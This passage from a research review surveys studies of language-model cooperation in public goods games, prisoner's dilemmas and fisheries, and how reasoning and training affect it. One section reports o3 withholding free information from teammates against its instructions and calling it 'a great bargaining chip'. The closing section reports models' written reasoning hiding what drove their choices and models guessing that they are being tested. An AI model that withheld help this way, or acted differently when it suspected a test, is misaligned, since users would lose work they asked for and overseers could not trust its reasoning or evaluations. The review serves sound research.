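Their robustness tests also suggest that o1-mini wasn't pursuing its long-term interest. When they raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, full cooperation became worth 70 tokens a round, and the loss from contributing 20 tokens fell from 15.4 to 12.9. This should have made a far-sighted agent more willing to cooperate, but o1-mini's average contribution fell from 5.4 tokens to 1.4, and the share of rounds in which it chose the sanctioning group fell from 28 per cent to 12. They ran only one game with the new multiplier, so chance could have produced the drop. Still, short-sighted selfishness fits o1-mini's behaviour better than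 careful calculation.

The behavior of o3-mini on its medium setting doesn't fit either kind of selfishness. In the games where all the agents gave 10 tokens and nobody punished anyone, a selfish agent would have tried giving less.

In another test, the researchers described the game as a community project, and o1-mini free-rode in 46 per cent of its decisions, down from 69 per cent, though it joined the sanctioning group no more often than before. Llama contributed at least 86 per cent of its tokens in every variation.

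### Rewards instead of punishment

People in the original experiment used 1.66 punishment tokens for every reward token. Every model used more rewards than punishments, with punishment-to-reward ratios from almost zero for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini on its high setting.

Among people, cooperation seems to have depended mostly on punishment. Gürerk found that people increased their next contribution by about 0.44 units for each punishment token they received, while rewards had no clear effect. In a later experiment where members could reward but not punish, cooperation started fairly high and then declined. Llama's agents kept contributing while mostly rewarding one another. When everyone rewards everyone equally, the agents only swap tokens, so they probably didn't need sanctions to keep cooperating.

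Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues didn't run the game without a sanctioning group, so their results can't show whether having one made any model more cooperative. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares games with and without a punishment stage. Adding that stage raised people's final-round contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

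## Do newer models and other tasks show the same pattern?

Most of the 2025 studies compared a reasoning model with a separately trained non-reasoning one. Several 2026 studies instead switched reasoning on and off in the same model. In these studies, reasoning sometimes increased cooperation and sometimes reduced it, depending heavily on the game and the goal given in the prompt.

### Reasoning on and off in the same model

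*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports the largest drops in cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues had copies of seven open-source models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, and varied how many past rounds each copy could see. Each round had a 99 per cent chance of leading to another, and they prompted the models to aim for high long-run earnings, so even a selfish player could earn more by cooperating.

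When shown 80 past rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time if it gave only its decision, but 6.9 per cent of the time if it had to write out its reasoning first. Requiring written reasoning lowered cooperation by 77.2 percentage points in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and by 64.7 in Gemma-3-12B. Liu and colleagues suggest that models often list past defections in their written reasoning, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

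But these are worst cases, because the researchers picked the game that strained each model most. Llama cooperated 100 per cent of the time in three of the four games while reasoning over the same 80 rounds, so its collapse in cooperation must have come from the fourth, a trust game. Reasoning didn't always make it defect. In the public goods game, Llama with reasoning cooperated 2.9 per cent of the time when it could see no past rounds, and 100 per cent when it could see one.

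Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that reasoning had almost no effect on cooperation. He tested 25 models on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 per cent of the time with thinking switched on and 28.5 per cent without it. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 and 39.8 per cent of the time. However, with thinking switched off, models could still write some reasoning before they chose, so this comparison may understate the effect of reasoning.

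Recent models may cooperate so little in one-shot dilemmas that reasoning cannot reduce their cooperation further. *CoopEval* reports that all six of its models defected throughout, with or without reasoning. However, its prompts gave the models selfish goals, so a model that defected was following its instructions. Li and Shirado's prompts set no goal.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, used a similar prompt and got the same result from eight of nine models, all but the oldest, GPT-4o. They then told each model how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone cooperator earns nothing. Suppose a model treats a similarity of *s* as the chance that the other player will make the same choice, and assumes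 that the other player will otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2*s* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better once *s* passes 50 per cent.

Gemini 3 Flash defected at low similarity and cooperated at high similarity at all four levels of reasoning effort tested. The switch was most gradual with a little reasoning and very sharp with a lot. More reasoning brought Gemini closer to the calculation, which favours defecting below a similarity threshold and cooperating above it. Each cooperation rate comes from only ten answers, so small differences between the levels mean little.

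Reasoning helped the group in an experiment from *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026). Five copies of a model fish a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round to stay in the game. They can propose laws, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can sustain a catch of only 28 units per round, but five agents need 35.

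Rehm ran this version 40 times, five for each of eight models, and counted a run as a success if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. One run succeeded without extended reasoning and 11 succeeded with it (p = 0.006). In all 11, the group had reduced its membership. Reasoning agents proposed more laws that expelled members and passed a larger share of them.

The lake could not feed all five agents, and reasoning made groups more likely to accept a loss that let some of them survive. Someone who thinks of cooperation as kindness may not count this as cooperation, because Rehm's measure does not treat expelling an agent as a failure. Even with reasoning, an average of only 0.82 of the five agents were left at the end, compared with 0.45 without it.

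### Newer generations of models

Cooperation changed far more between model generations than it did when Affonso switched thinking on. Among OpenAI's smallest models, it fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. The most cooperative model was Claude Opus 4.6, at 71.5 per cent. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

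The figures for the largest models are less certain because Affonso ran them only once in each condition and only against simple programs such as tit-for-tat, while the smaller models also played one another. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected, so its overall cooperation rate depends heavily on who it plays.

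The last round is more revealing, because the models had been told how many rounds there would be and nobody could punish a final defection. People typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in that round, while Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round 9 and in none in round 10, so its earlier cooperation looks like a way to earn more in later rounds.

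de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with older models that answer without extended reasoning. One of their games was a harmony game, in which cooperating always earns a player more, as in Rand and Kraft-Todd's sixfold public goods game. The newer models cooperated almost uniformly in it, while the older ones had often failed to. Here the generation that reasons cooperated more, presumably because it understood the payoffs better. But de Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations also differ in size, training data and safety training.

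Other experiments suggest that reasoning models respond strongly to whether cooperation can benefit them. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents could gossip about how others had treated them. When the game had a known end, reasoning models always defected, while some ordinary chat models kept cooperating to their own disadvantage. When the game had no fixed end, models generally cooperated more when future rounds counted for more, and this pattern was clearest among the reasoning models. *CoopEval* found that models cooperated most when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on their choices, or let a mediator whose rules everyone knew decide for them.

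Payoffs can't explain everything, though. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that reasoning models never cooperated in a public goods game with punishment, but always did once they could message each other. The messages weren't binding, so a purely selfish player could have promised to contribute and then kept its tokens.

None of these studies tests GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so they don't show how reasoning affects cooperation in the leading models of December 2026.

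### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested whether models help each other when help is free. This removes a possible explanation for a model keeping its points in a social dilemma, which is that it has worked out what earns it the most. Ten copies of a model work for 20 rounds on tasks worth $10,000 each. Every task requires four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold at first. Agents can request and send as many pieces as they like at no charge, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

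An agent earns only from the tasks it completes, and helping another agent complete a task doesn't reduce its earnings. A selfish agent therefore gains nothing directly by refusing, and an agent that follows its instructions should always share. The only selfish reason to hold back would be to bargain for something in return, but that is a poor plan in a group of identical agents, because they may all wait for another to share first.

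On average, a simple program completed 204 tasks by asking for everything it needed and sending everything others asked for. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 16.9 per cent of that. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues ran the game twice more, once with a program making all the requests and once with a program answering them all.

| Model | Model does everything | Computer makes the requests | Computer shares the information |
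|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

The figures are percentages of the program's 204 tasks. o3 did nearly everything else right when the computer shared information on its behalf. But the group did as badly as before when the computer made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 understood the task and withheld information. Gemini 2.5 Flash readily shared information but was bad at asking for what it needed or at submitting finished work.

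The o3-mini results make explanations of this kind less certain. Without intervention, o3-mini answered 94.6 per cent of requests truthfully, but its output fell by two thirds when the computer made the requests. A model that rarely refuses shouldn't do worse because others ask for more. Perhaps it couldn't keep up with so many requests, in which case the test measures more than willingness to help.

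Agents wrote private notes each round, and 39.3 per cent of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip". The game has no market, so o3 seems to have treated a shared job as a negotiation.

A bonus of $1,000 for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about 100 tasks. Explaining the best procedure (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) raised output by 83 per cent, and hiding the other agents' earnings raised it by 22 per cent. Even with the bonus, o3 completed only about half as many tasks as the program.

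The paper's data show no clear correlation between general ability and performance across the eight models (r = 0.16, p = 0.71), although its title suggests that stronger models cooperate less. The best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a reasoning model like o3, and the worst, GPT-4.1-mini, is not, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Larger stakes and the power to refuse

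A selfish player should give nothing in a dictator game but something in an ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) tests whether ten models respond to this difference. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc adapted an experiment from villages in north-east India, in which people divided sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and added a stake of 200,000 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each condition.

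Only five of the ten models offered more when the other side could refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the highest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, where the other side could not refuse. The risk of refusal can't explain their generosity, and Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models failed to tell the two games apart. Newer models did not reliably do better, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the ten, was among those that generally offered more when refusal was possible.

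DeepSeek-R1 behaved most like a purely self-interested player. It gave almost nothing as a dictator, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee. A responder who cared only about money would accept that, but people often reject offers below 20 per cent. The same model had given away over a quarter of its points in Li and Shirado's dictator game. The wording may explain the difference, because the instructions from the Indian experiment were meant to draw out low offers.

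In India, people offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model to do so consistently. Kundu and colleagues found that multiplying the payoffs by ten in prisoner's dilemmas did not change the models' behaviour much. The model experiments involved no real money, so they show only how models respond to large numbers in a prompt.

### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

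Researchers have also tried to steer a model's reasoning towards the group's interests. An early example comes from GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Rehm later adapted. In its fishery, as *Kant-Q* (2026) describes it, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit.

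If each of the five agents takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If only one agent takes 20, it gets 10 extra tons and the lake recovers to 80, which may seem a small loss. An agent that considers only its own catch can easily miss that no fish are left if all five take 20.

Most groups of models in the original study failed to preserve the resource. Piatti and colleagues therefore added "universalisation", a line telling each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it was about to. This made the resource last longer. *Theory of Scene* (2026), a later study of coordination between models, removed the line from its version of GovSim on the grounds that it gives agents reasoning they should produce themselves.

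The closest tests on recent reasoning models use different prompts. Kundu and colleagues gave models a similarity score, which is a reason to expect that others will choose as they do. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated at 100 per cent. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own earnings and rarely about the group's. With three players instead of two, only Gemini 3 Flash still cooperated at high rates.

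Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, told three reasoning models (Qwen 3.8, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer) what share of a community thought it good to cooperate. One game was a snowdrift game, in which a player does best to cooperate if the other player defects. If both players cooperate, each earns $2.25. A lone cooperator earns $1.50, a lone defector earns $3, and two defectors earn nothing. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 1.5 + 0.75*p* on average and defecting earns 3*p*, so defecting earns more when *p* is above two thirds.

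When the prompt gave only the payoffs and the community's view, all three models stopped cooperating at about that point. They apparently treated widespread support for cooperation as a sign that the other player would cooperate and could be exploited. When the prompt said that the user also cared about agreeing with the community and acting consistently, cooperation instead generally rose with the community's support for it.

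In the prisoner's dilemma, the same addition worked only when the models just had to choose. When they also had to state publicly what others should do, they endorsed cooperation but almost never cooperated. Klingborg and colleagues suggest that stating a belief gave the models an easy way to conform. Because the wish to conform came from the prompt, the experiment shows that reasoning can serve a social goal, but not whether the models would adopt one unprompted.

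Wording had an even larger effect in Rehm's fishery. When agents voted on a law that would remove them from the group, one sentence of framing could raise their approval from 2.5 to 91 per cent.

### Training models to cooperate

A prompt works only while someone includes it, so some researchers have tried to change the models themselves. Liu and colleagues collected reasoning from public goods games that looked ahead to long-term benefits, and trained Mistral-7B to reason in the same way. With 80 past rounds in view, its cooperation rose in all four games:

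| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100.0% |

They chose the examples for their style of reasoning, regardless of the final decision, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. It can't merely have memorised an answer, because the cooperative option had a different label in some of the other games. The model played against copies of itself, so these results don't show how it would do against a player that exploits cooperators.

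*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) addresses that problem. It reports that ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas makes initially cooperative models opportunistic, to the point that they can exploit even advanced models. It also tests an alternative, Advantage Alignment, which trains each agent to account for how its opponents learn. In three two-player dilemmas, agents trained this way earned higher combined payoffs and still resisted exploitation by greedy opponents.

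## Is reasoning the cause, and is it the same effect as in people?

### Switching reasoning on in one model

OpenAI's o1 cooperated far less than GPT-4o, but OpenAI had also trained it differently, so that comparison can't show that reasoning caused the difference. Li and Shirado provide better evidence by comparing the same models with and without reasoning. In the public goods game, reasoning sharply reduced GPT-4o's contributions and cut Qwen3-30B's to zero, but barely changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Reasoning can therefore lower cooperation, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the model.

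Even switching thinking on or off within one model may change more than the amount of reasoning, because developers can train the two modes differently. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *Coopshift* how NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade, a single model with both modes. In one stage, NVIDIA rewarded the model for following explicit instructions, but only with thinking switched off. A comparison of the two modes would therefore reflect differences in training as well as in the amount of reasoning.

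The order of the answers may also have affected the results, because Li and Shirado always listed cooperation first. If a model that answers at once tends to pick the first option, and reasoning removes that tendency, cooperation will fall for a reason unrelated to generosity. SmolLM2, a model tested in *Coopshift*, was probably responding to the position or label of the options. Before any further training, it chose the cooperative action at least 99 per cent of the time in five games, whatever the payoffs, yet it claimed close to the minimum in the traveler's dilemma, where two players each claim a sum and cooperating means claiming a lot. But order can't explain the smaller gifts in the dictator game.

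The prompts also don't specify whose interests the model should serve. They describe a study in which the model takes part and can earn points. A model could treat the points as its own, imitate a typical participant, or act for an imagined user who wants to earn as much as possible. Imitating a participant would often mean contributing, while acting for that user would mean keeping the points. Reasoning could change which of these interpretations a model adopts without changing how much weight it gives to the group.

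### Four explanations for the drop

If reasoning does lower cooperation, there are several possible reasons, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Reasoning works out the payoffs | Cooperation falls only where keeping the points earns more |
| Training on problems with one right answer favours the textbook solution | Cooperation falls after such training, even if the model already wrote out its reasoning |
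| Reasoning helps the model recognise a famous game | The model gives the usual answer even when the payoffs are different |
| Training to be agreeable makes quick answers generous | Quick answers become more cooperative after that training |

These explanations are compatible. A model could have a generous default because of one stage of training and abandon it after calculating the payoffs.

### Calculation needs a goal

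Models working out which choice gives the higher payoff can explain much of the recent evidence. de Melo and colleagues found that newer models cooperated almost uniformly when cooperating always gave the higher payoff. Kundu and colleagues found that more reasoning made Gemini switch more sharply between defecting and cooperating as the better-paying choice changed.

But arithmetic favours keeping the points only if a model gives more weight to its own loss than to the group's gain. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, a player who contributes loses 50 points and the group gains 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about the same payoffs as o1 and still nearly always contributed.

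What a model reasons about also affects whether it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues had models reason about 80 past rounds of a trust game, then replaced all but the latest two rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, even though the prompt still contained 80 rounds and the models still wrote out their reasoning. Models also didn't always retaliate when they noticed past defections. Some, including Llama-3.3-70B, mentioned defection in up to about 90 per cent of their reasoning and still cooperated at high rates overall.

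Researchers could isolate the effect of calculation by giving GPT-4o the worked payoffs and asking for an immediate answer. If its contributions fell as far as they did after five reasoning steps, knowing the payoffs would be enough to explain the drop. If they stayed as high as they were without reasoning, something else in the reasoning would have to explain it.

### Does training lower cooperation by itself?

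*Coopshift* comes closer to separating the effects of training from those of reasoning. Liu and colleagues compared seven model families after pretraining on large amounts of text, after training on example answers, and after further training with preferences or rewards. At every stage, the models wrote a rationale before choosing, so differences between stages can't be explained simply by some versions reasoning and others not.

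The table shows how often four of these families contributed in public goods games of 200 rounds, with up to 40 past rounds visible.

| Model family | After pretraining | After example answers | After further training | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 99% | 36% | 4% | Rewards for solving mathematics problems |
| Llama/Tülu-3-8B | 98% | 38% | 30% | Comparisons of better and worse answers |
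| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 16% | 53% | 41% | Rewards based on human preferences |
| Mistral/Zephyr-7B | 48% | 54% | 89% | Comparisons of better and worse answers |

Averaged over all seven families, contributions fell from 58 to 38 per cent after training on example answers, and were 37 per cent after further training. Training can therefore greatly reduce contributions in models that were already writing out reasons. A similar drop between GPT-4o and o1 could come partly from training, although the *Coopshift* models are much smaller and play a repeated game. Because results differed between families, we can learn little about training in general from one pair of models.

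DeepSeekMath fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer makes models less cooperative, but Nemotron-Cascade doesn't. NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Cascade on mathematics after rewarding it for answers people preferred and for following instructions. Across five games, the mathematics training changed its cooperation from 67.1 to 65.8 per cent in single decisions and from 53.1 to 54.2 per cent in long games, differences small enough to be due to chance. Later training on programming lowered cooperation in single decisions to about 61 per cent, still a modest change. The earlier stages may have made the model's cooperation more stable, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell.

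Training may also make the textbook solution more prominent even when a model writes no reasoning. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) had models predict people's choices in 2,416 one-shot games. They took the predictions from the probability each model gave to each choice, so the models wrote no chain of thought. Models with training beyond pretraining made predictions closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone and which, in a prisoner's dilemma, is for both players to defect.

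These models also predicted people's behaviour better than their pretrained versions did in about four-fifths of comparisons. But in games with several rounds, the pretrained versions predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the later training favours accounts of how people should behave over accounts of how they do. The experiment supports the textbook explanation only indirectly, because predicting that someone will defect is different from defecting.

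### Does the model recognise the game?

Prisoner's dilemmas and ultimatum games appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Kundu and colleagues found signs of this when they replaced the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma with a ranking of the outcomes. The models had no numbers to calculate with, so in their reasoning they filled some in, usually the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and calculated from those. They both recognized the game and calculated, so a correct calculation in the reasoning doesn't rule out recall.

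*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a version of the ultimatum game that can distinguish a model that calculates its own payoff from one that repeats what people usually do in the standard game. In this version, a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A model that calculates its payoff should therefore reject an offer of 33 or 37 points, while one that repeats the usual human response would probably accept it. The same model plays both roles and might never make itself an offer in that range, so the researchers also present nine fixed offers between 10 and 50 points, 20 times each.

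They also change the payoffs of a repeated dilemma so that cooperating always earns more. They separately test whether the model can name each game from its instructions, and in another condition they name the game in the prompt. Running the same tests with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning makes models rely more on the well-known answer or helps them detect that it no longer applies.

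### Where does the generous default come from?

*Coopshift* gives some support to the idea that training on human preferences makes models' default answers generous. In one-shot public goods games, versions with further training contributed 8.6 percentage points more on average than versions trained only on example answers. In the other four games where all players have the same two options, the average difference ranged from −1.7 to 3.5 points and varied widely between model families. Over 200 rounds, the advantage in the public goods game disappeared.

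Nemotron-Cascade had the clearest rise in cooperation, but part of it was a recovery from an earlier fall. Its cooperation in single decisions fell from 55.4 to 39.9 per cent after training on example answers, went back to 55.9 per cent after training on human preferences, and rose to 67.1 per cent after training to follow instructions. These models also wrote a rationale each time, so the results don't show how they would have answered immediately.

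On balance, calculation combined with a goal of earning more for oneself explains the most. It accounts for cooperation when cooperating earns more and defection when it doesn't. The evidence is weaker on where that goal comes from when the prompt doesn't set one, though training seems to matter a great deal.

### How the models became evidence for a human pattern

Li and Shirado took the name "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" from the 2012 paper on people. In their introduction, they present that paper's result as showing that people cooperate more when forced to decide quickly, and ask whether reasoning models can overcome "this limitation of human cognition". They later acknowledge that human experiments have had mixed results, citing the failed replications of 2013 and 2014 and Rand's 2016 meta-analysis. They attribute the mixed results partly to limited experimental control,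 and argue that language models allow more control.

They don't cite the 21-laboratory replication of 2017, which found no effect of time pressure when all participants were included, or the 2020 meta-analysis by Kvarven and colleagues. This evidence doesn't affect their results on models, but it weakens the claim that the models mirror people. The pooled human experiments are consistent with an average effect of at most 1 or 2 percentage points, while reasoning lowered contributions by 64 points in Qwen3-30B. Better control over a model's reasoning also can't establish how deliberation affects cooperation in people, because the models are not a sample of people.

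### What people and models knew

The two kinds of experiment also gave their players different information.

| | People in the 21 laboratories | Li and Shirado's models |
|---|---|---|
| Future rounds | None: "the interaction is over" after one decision | Future interaction is "uncertain" |
| Payoffs | Worked examples, and a statement that contributing loses money | Rules only |
| Choice | Any amount up to $4, on a slider that starts in the middle | All or nothing, with contributing listed first |
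| What the experimenters varied | Time to decide | Reasoning text, or the model itself |

The people and the models learned the payoffs differently, and the difference matters. Bouwmeester and colleagues told everyone, including people under time pressure, that contributing would lose them money, so a hurried participant who had read the instructions didn't need to calculate anything. A model that answers at once has only the rules, and Li and Shirado didn't test whether it could identify which option earned more. When such a model contributes, it may be more like a confused participant than an intuitive one, and reasoning may simply clear up the confusion.

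The social heuristics hypothesis makes a clear prediction for people because they played a one-shot game. If a model isn't told whether another round will follow, the better choice depends on whether it treats the game as one-shot or repeated.

Suppose that the other three players in the public goods game contribute until someone keeps their points, and never contribute again after that. A player who keeps 100 points gains 50 in that round, but loses 100 in every later round compared with continued cooperation. If each round leads to another with probability *q*, the expected number of later rounds is *q*/(1 − *q*). Contributing then earns more if

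100*q*/(1 − *q*) > 50

which is true when *q* is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping the points gains 100 at first, so *q* has to be above one half. The prompts give no value for *q* and don't say how the others behave. A selfish model that reasons well could therefore contribute or keep its points, and neither choice would count against the hypothesis.

In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues tested how much this information matters. They told models either that the current round was the last, or that another would follow with 99 per cent probability and that they should aim for the most points in the long run. In one test, where models wrote a rationale and saw no past rounds, those with the most training contributed about 63 per cent of the time if the game might continue and 47 per cent if it was ending. In another, where models gave only an action, the most-trained models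 contributed about 4 percentage points less often if the game might continue than if it was ending.

This resembles Bear and Rand's model, in which agents have to deliberate to tell a repeated game from a one-shot one. But the tests differed in their payoffs and in the past records they showed, so the rationale may not explain the contrast. Models that gave only an action could also take the future into account. In a resource-sharing game, they chose restraint 15 percentage points more often when told that the game might continue.

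### The best case for the parallel

A model's quick answer comes from training. The model has never needed a neighbour's help or lost a reputation, so it can't have acquired a cooperative habit in the way the social heuristics hypothesis describes. Someone could still argue that the two kinds of habit work alike, because both people and models learn responses that were usually rewarded, whether by personal benefit or by raters' approval. Both then apply a general response to an unusual game, where further thought may reveal that cooperating earns less.

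Bear and Rand's mathematics allows this reading because it requires only that successful strategies become more common, whether through inheritance or imitation. De Melo and colleagues make a similar comparison, calling a model's immediate answer System 1 and its extended reasoning System 2.

The comparison is weakest in explaining why cooperation would become the habit. In Bear and Rand's model, cooperation spreads because partners return it. Raters who approve of a language model's considerate answer don't reciprocate in a later round, and they would probably approve even if the answer described cooperating with a habitual free-rider. Training could therefore make a language model generous by default whether or not generosity usually benefits it. Bear and Rand's agents also give up some of their payoff to deliberate, so they do it selectively, while in most of these experiments the researchers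 decide whether the language model reasons.

If people and models share this habit, models trained in long games where cooperation is rewarded should give cooperative immediate answers in one-shot games, and models trained where it isn't rewarded should give selfish ones. Reasoning should then reduce cooperation only in the first group. Peysakhovich and Rand ran a similar experiment on people, using long and short prisoner's dilemmas. Comparing existing models can't replace this test on models, because nobody chose their training to create different habits of cooperation.

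### Reasoning that leaves no text

Researchers can see the reasoning in experiments on models, which is a great advantage over time-pressure experiments on people. That advantage is shrinking because models increasingly reason without visible text, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

A model that writes nothing before it answers may still have worked out the payoffs. Switching on visible reasoning would then change little, even if calculation had already lowered the model's cooperation. This could be one reason Affonso found almost no difference when he switched thinking on. People can likewise deliberate before an experimenter's timer starts.

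Visible reasoning may also leave out what decided the choice. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) varied facts about the other party and compared the effect on models' choices with the reasons the models gave. One model, deciding whether to give a counterpart its preferred tasks, chose noticeably differently from other models when the counterpart was connected with video games. Its chain of thought didn't clearly attribute this to the video game connection. For closed models, the researchers had only the provider's summaries of the reasoning, which revealed even less. They recommend varying one fact at a time and watching how the choices change, as well as reading the reasoning.

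Yadav and colleagues likewise warn that a model's reasoning may justify a choice instead of determining it. Their results also show that a model's private notes can be a poor guide to how much it will help the group. GPT-4.1-mini almost never wrote about withholding information, yet it completed the fewest tasks because it was bad at the job.

Models sometimes write that they think they are being tested, as *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* also found. Li and Shirado begin their prompts by telling the model that it is participating in a study. A model with more room to reason can give more thought to which answer the researchers want, much as people told to use their hearts or their brains may guess what the experimenter wants. Hiding the purpose of the game, for example by placing the same payoffs inside an ordinary work task, would help separate the effect of that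 guess from the model's response to the dilemma.
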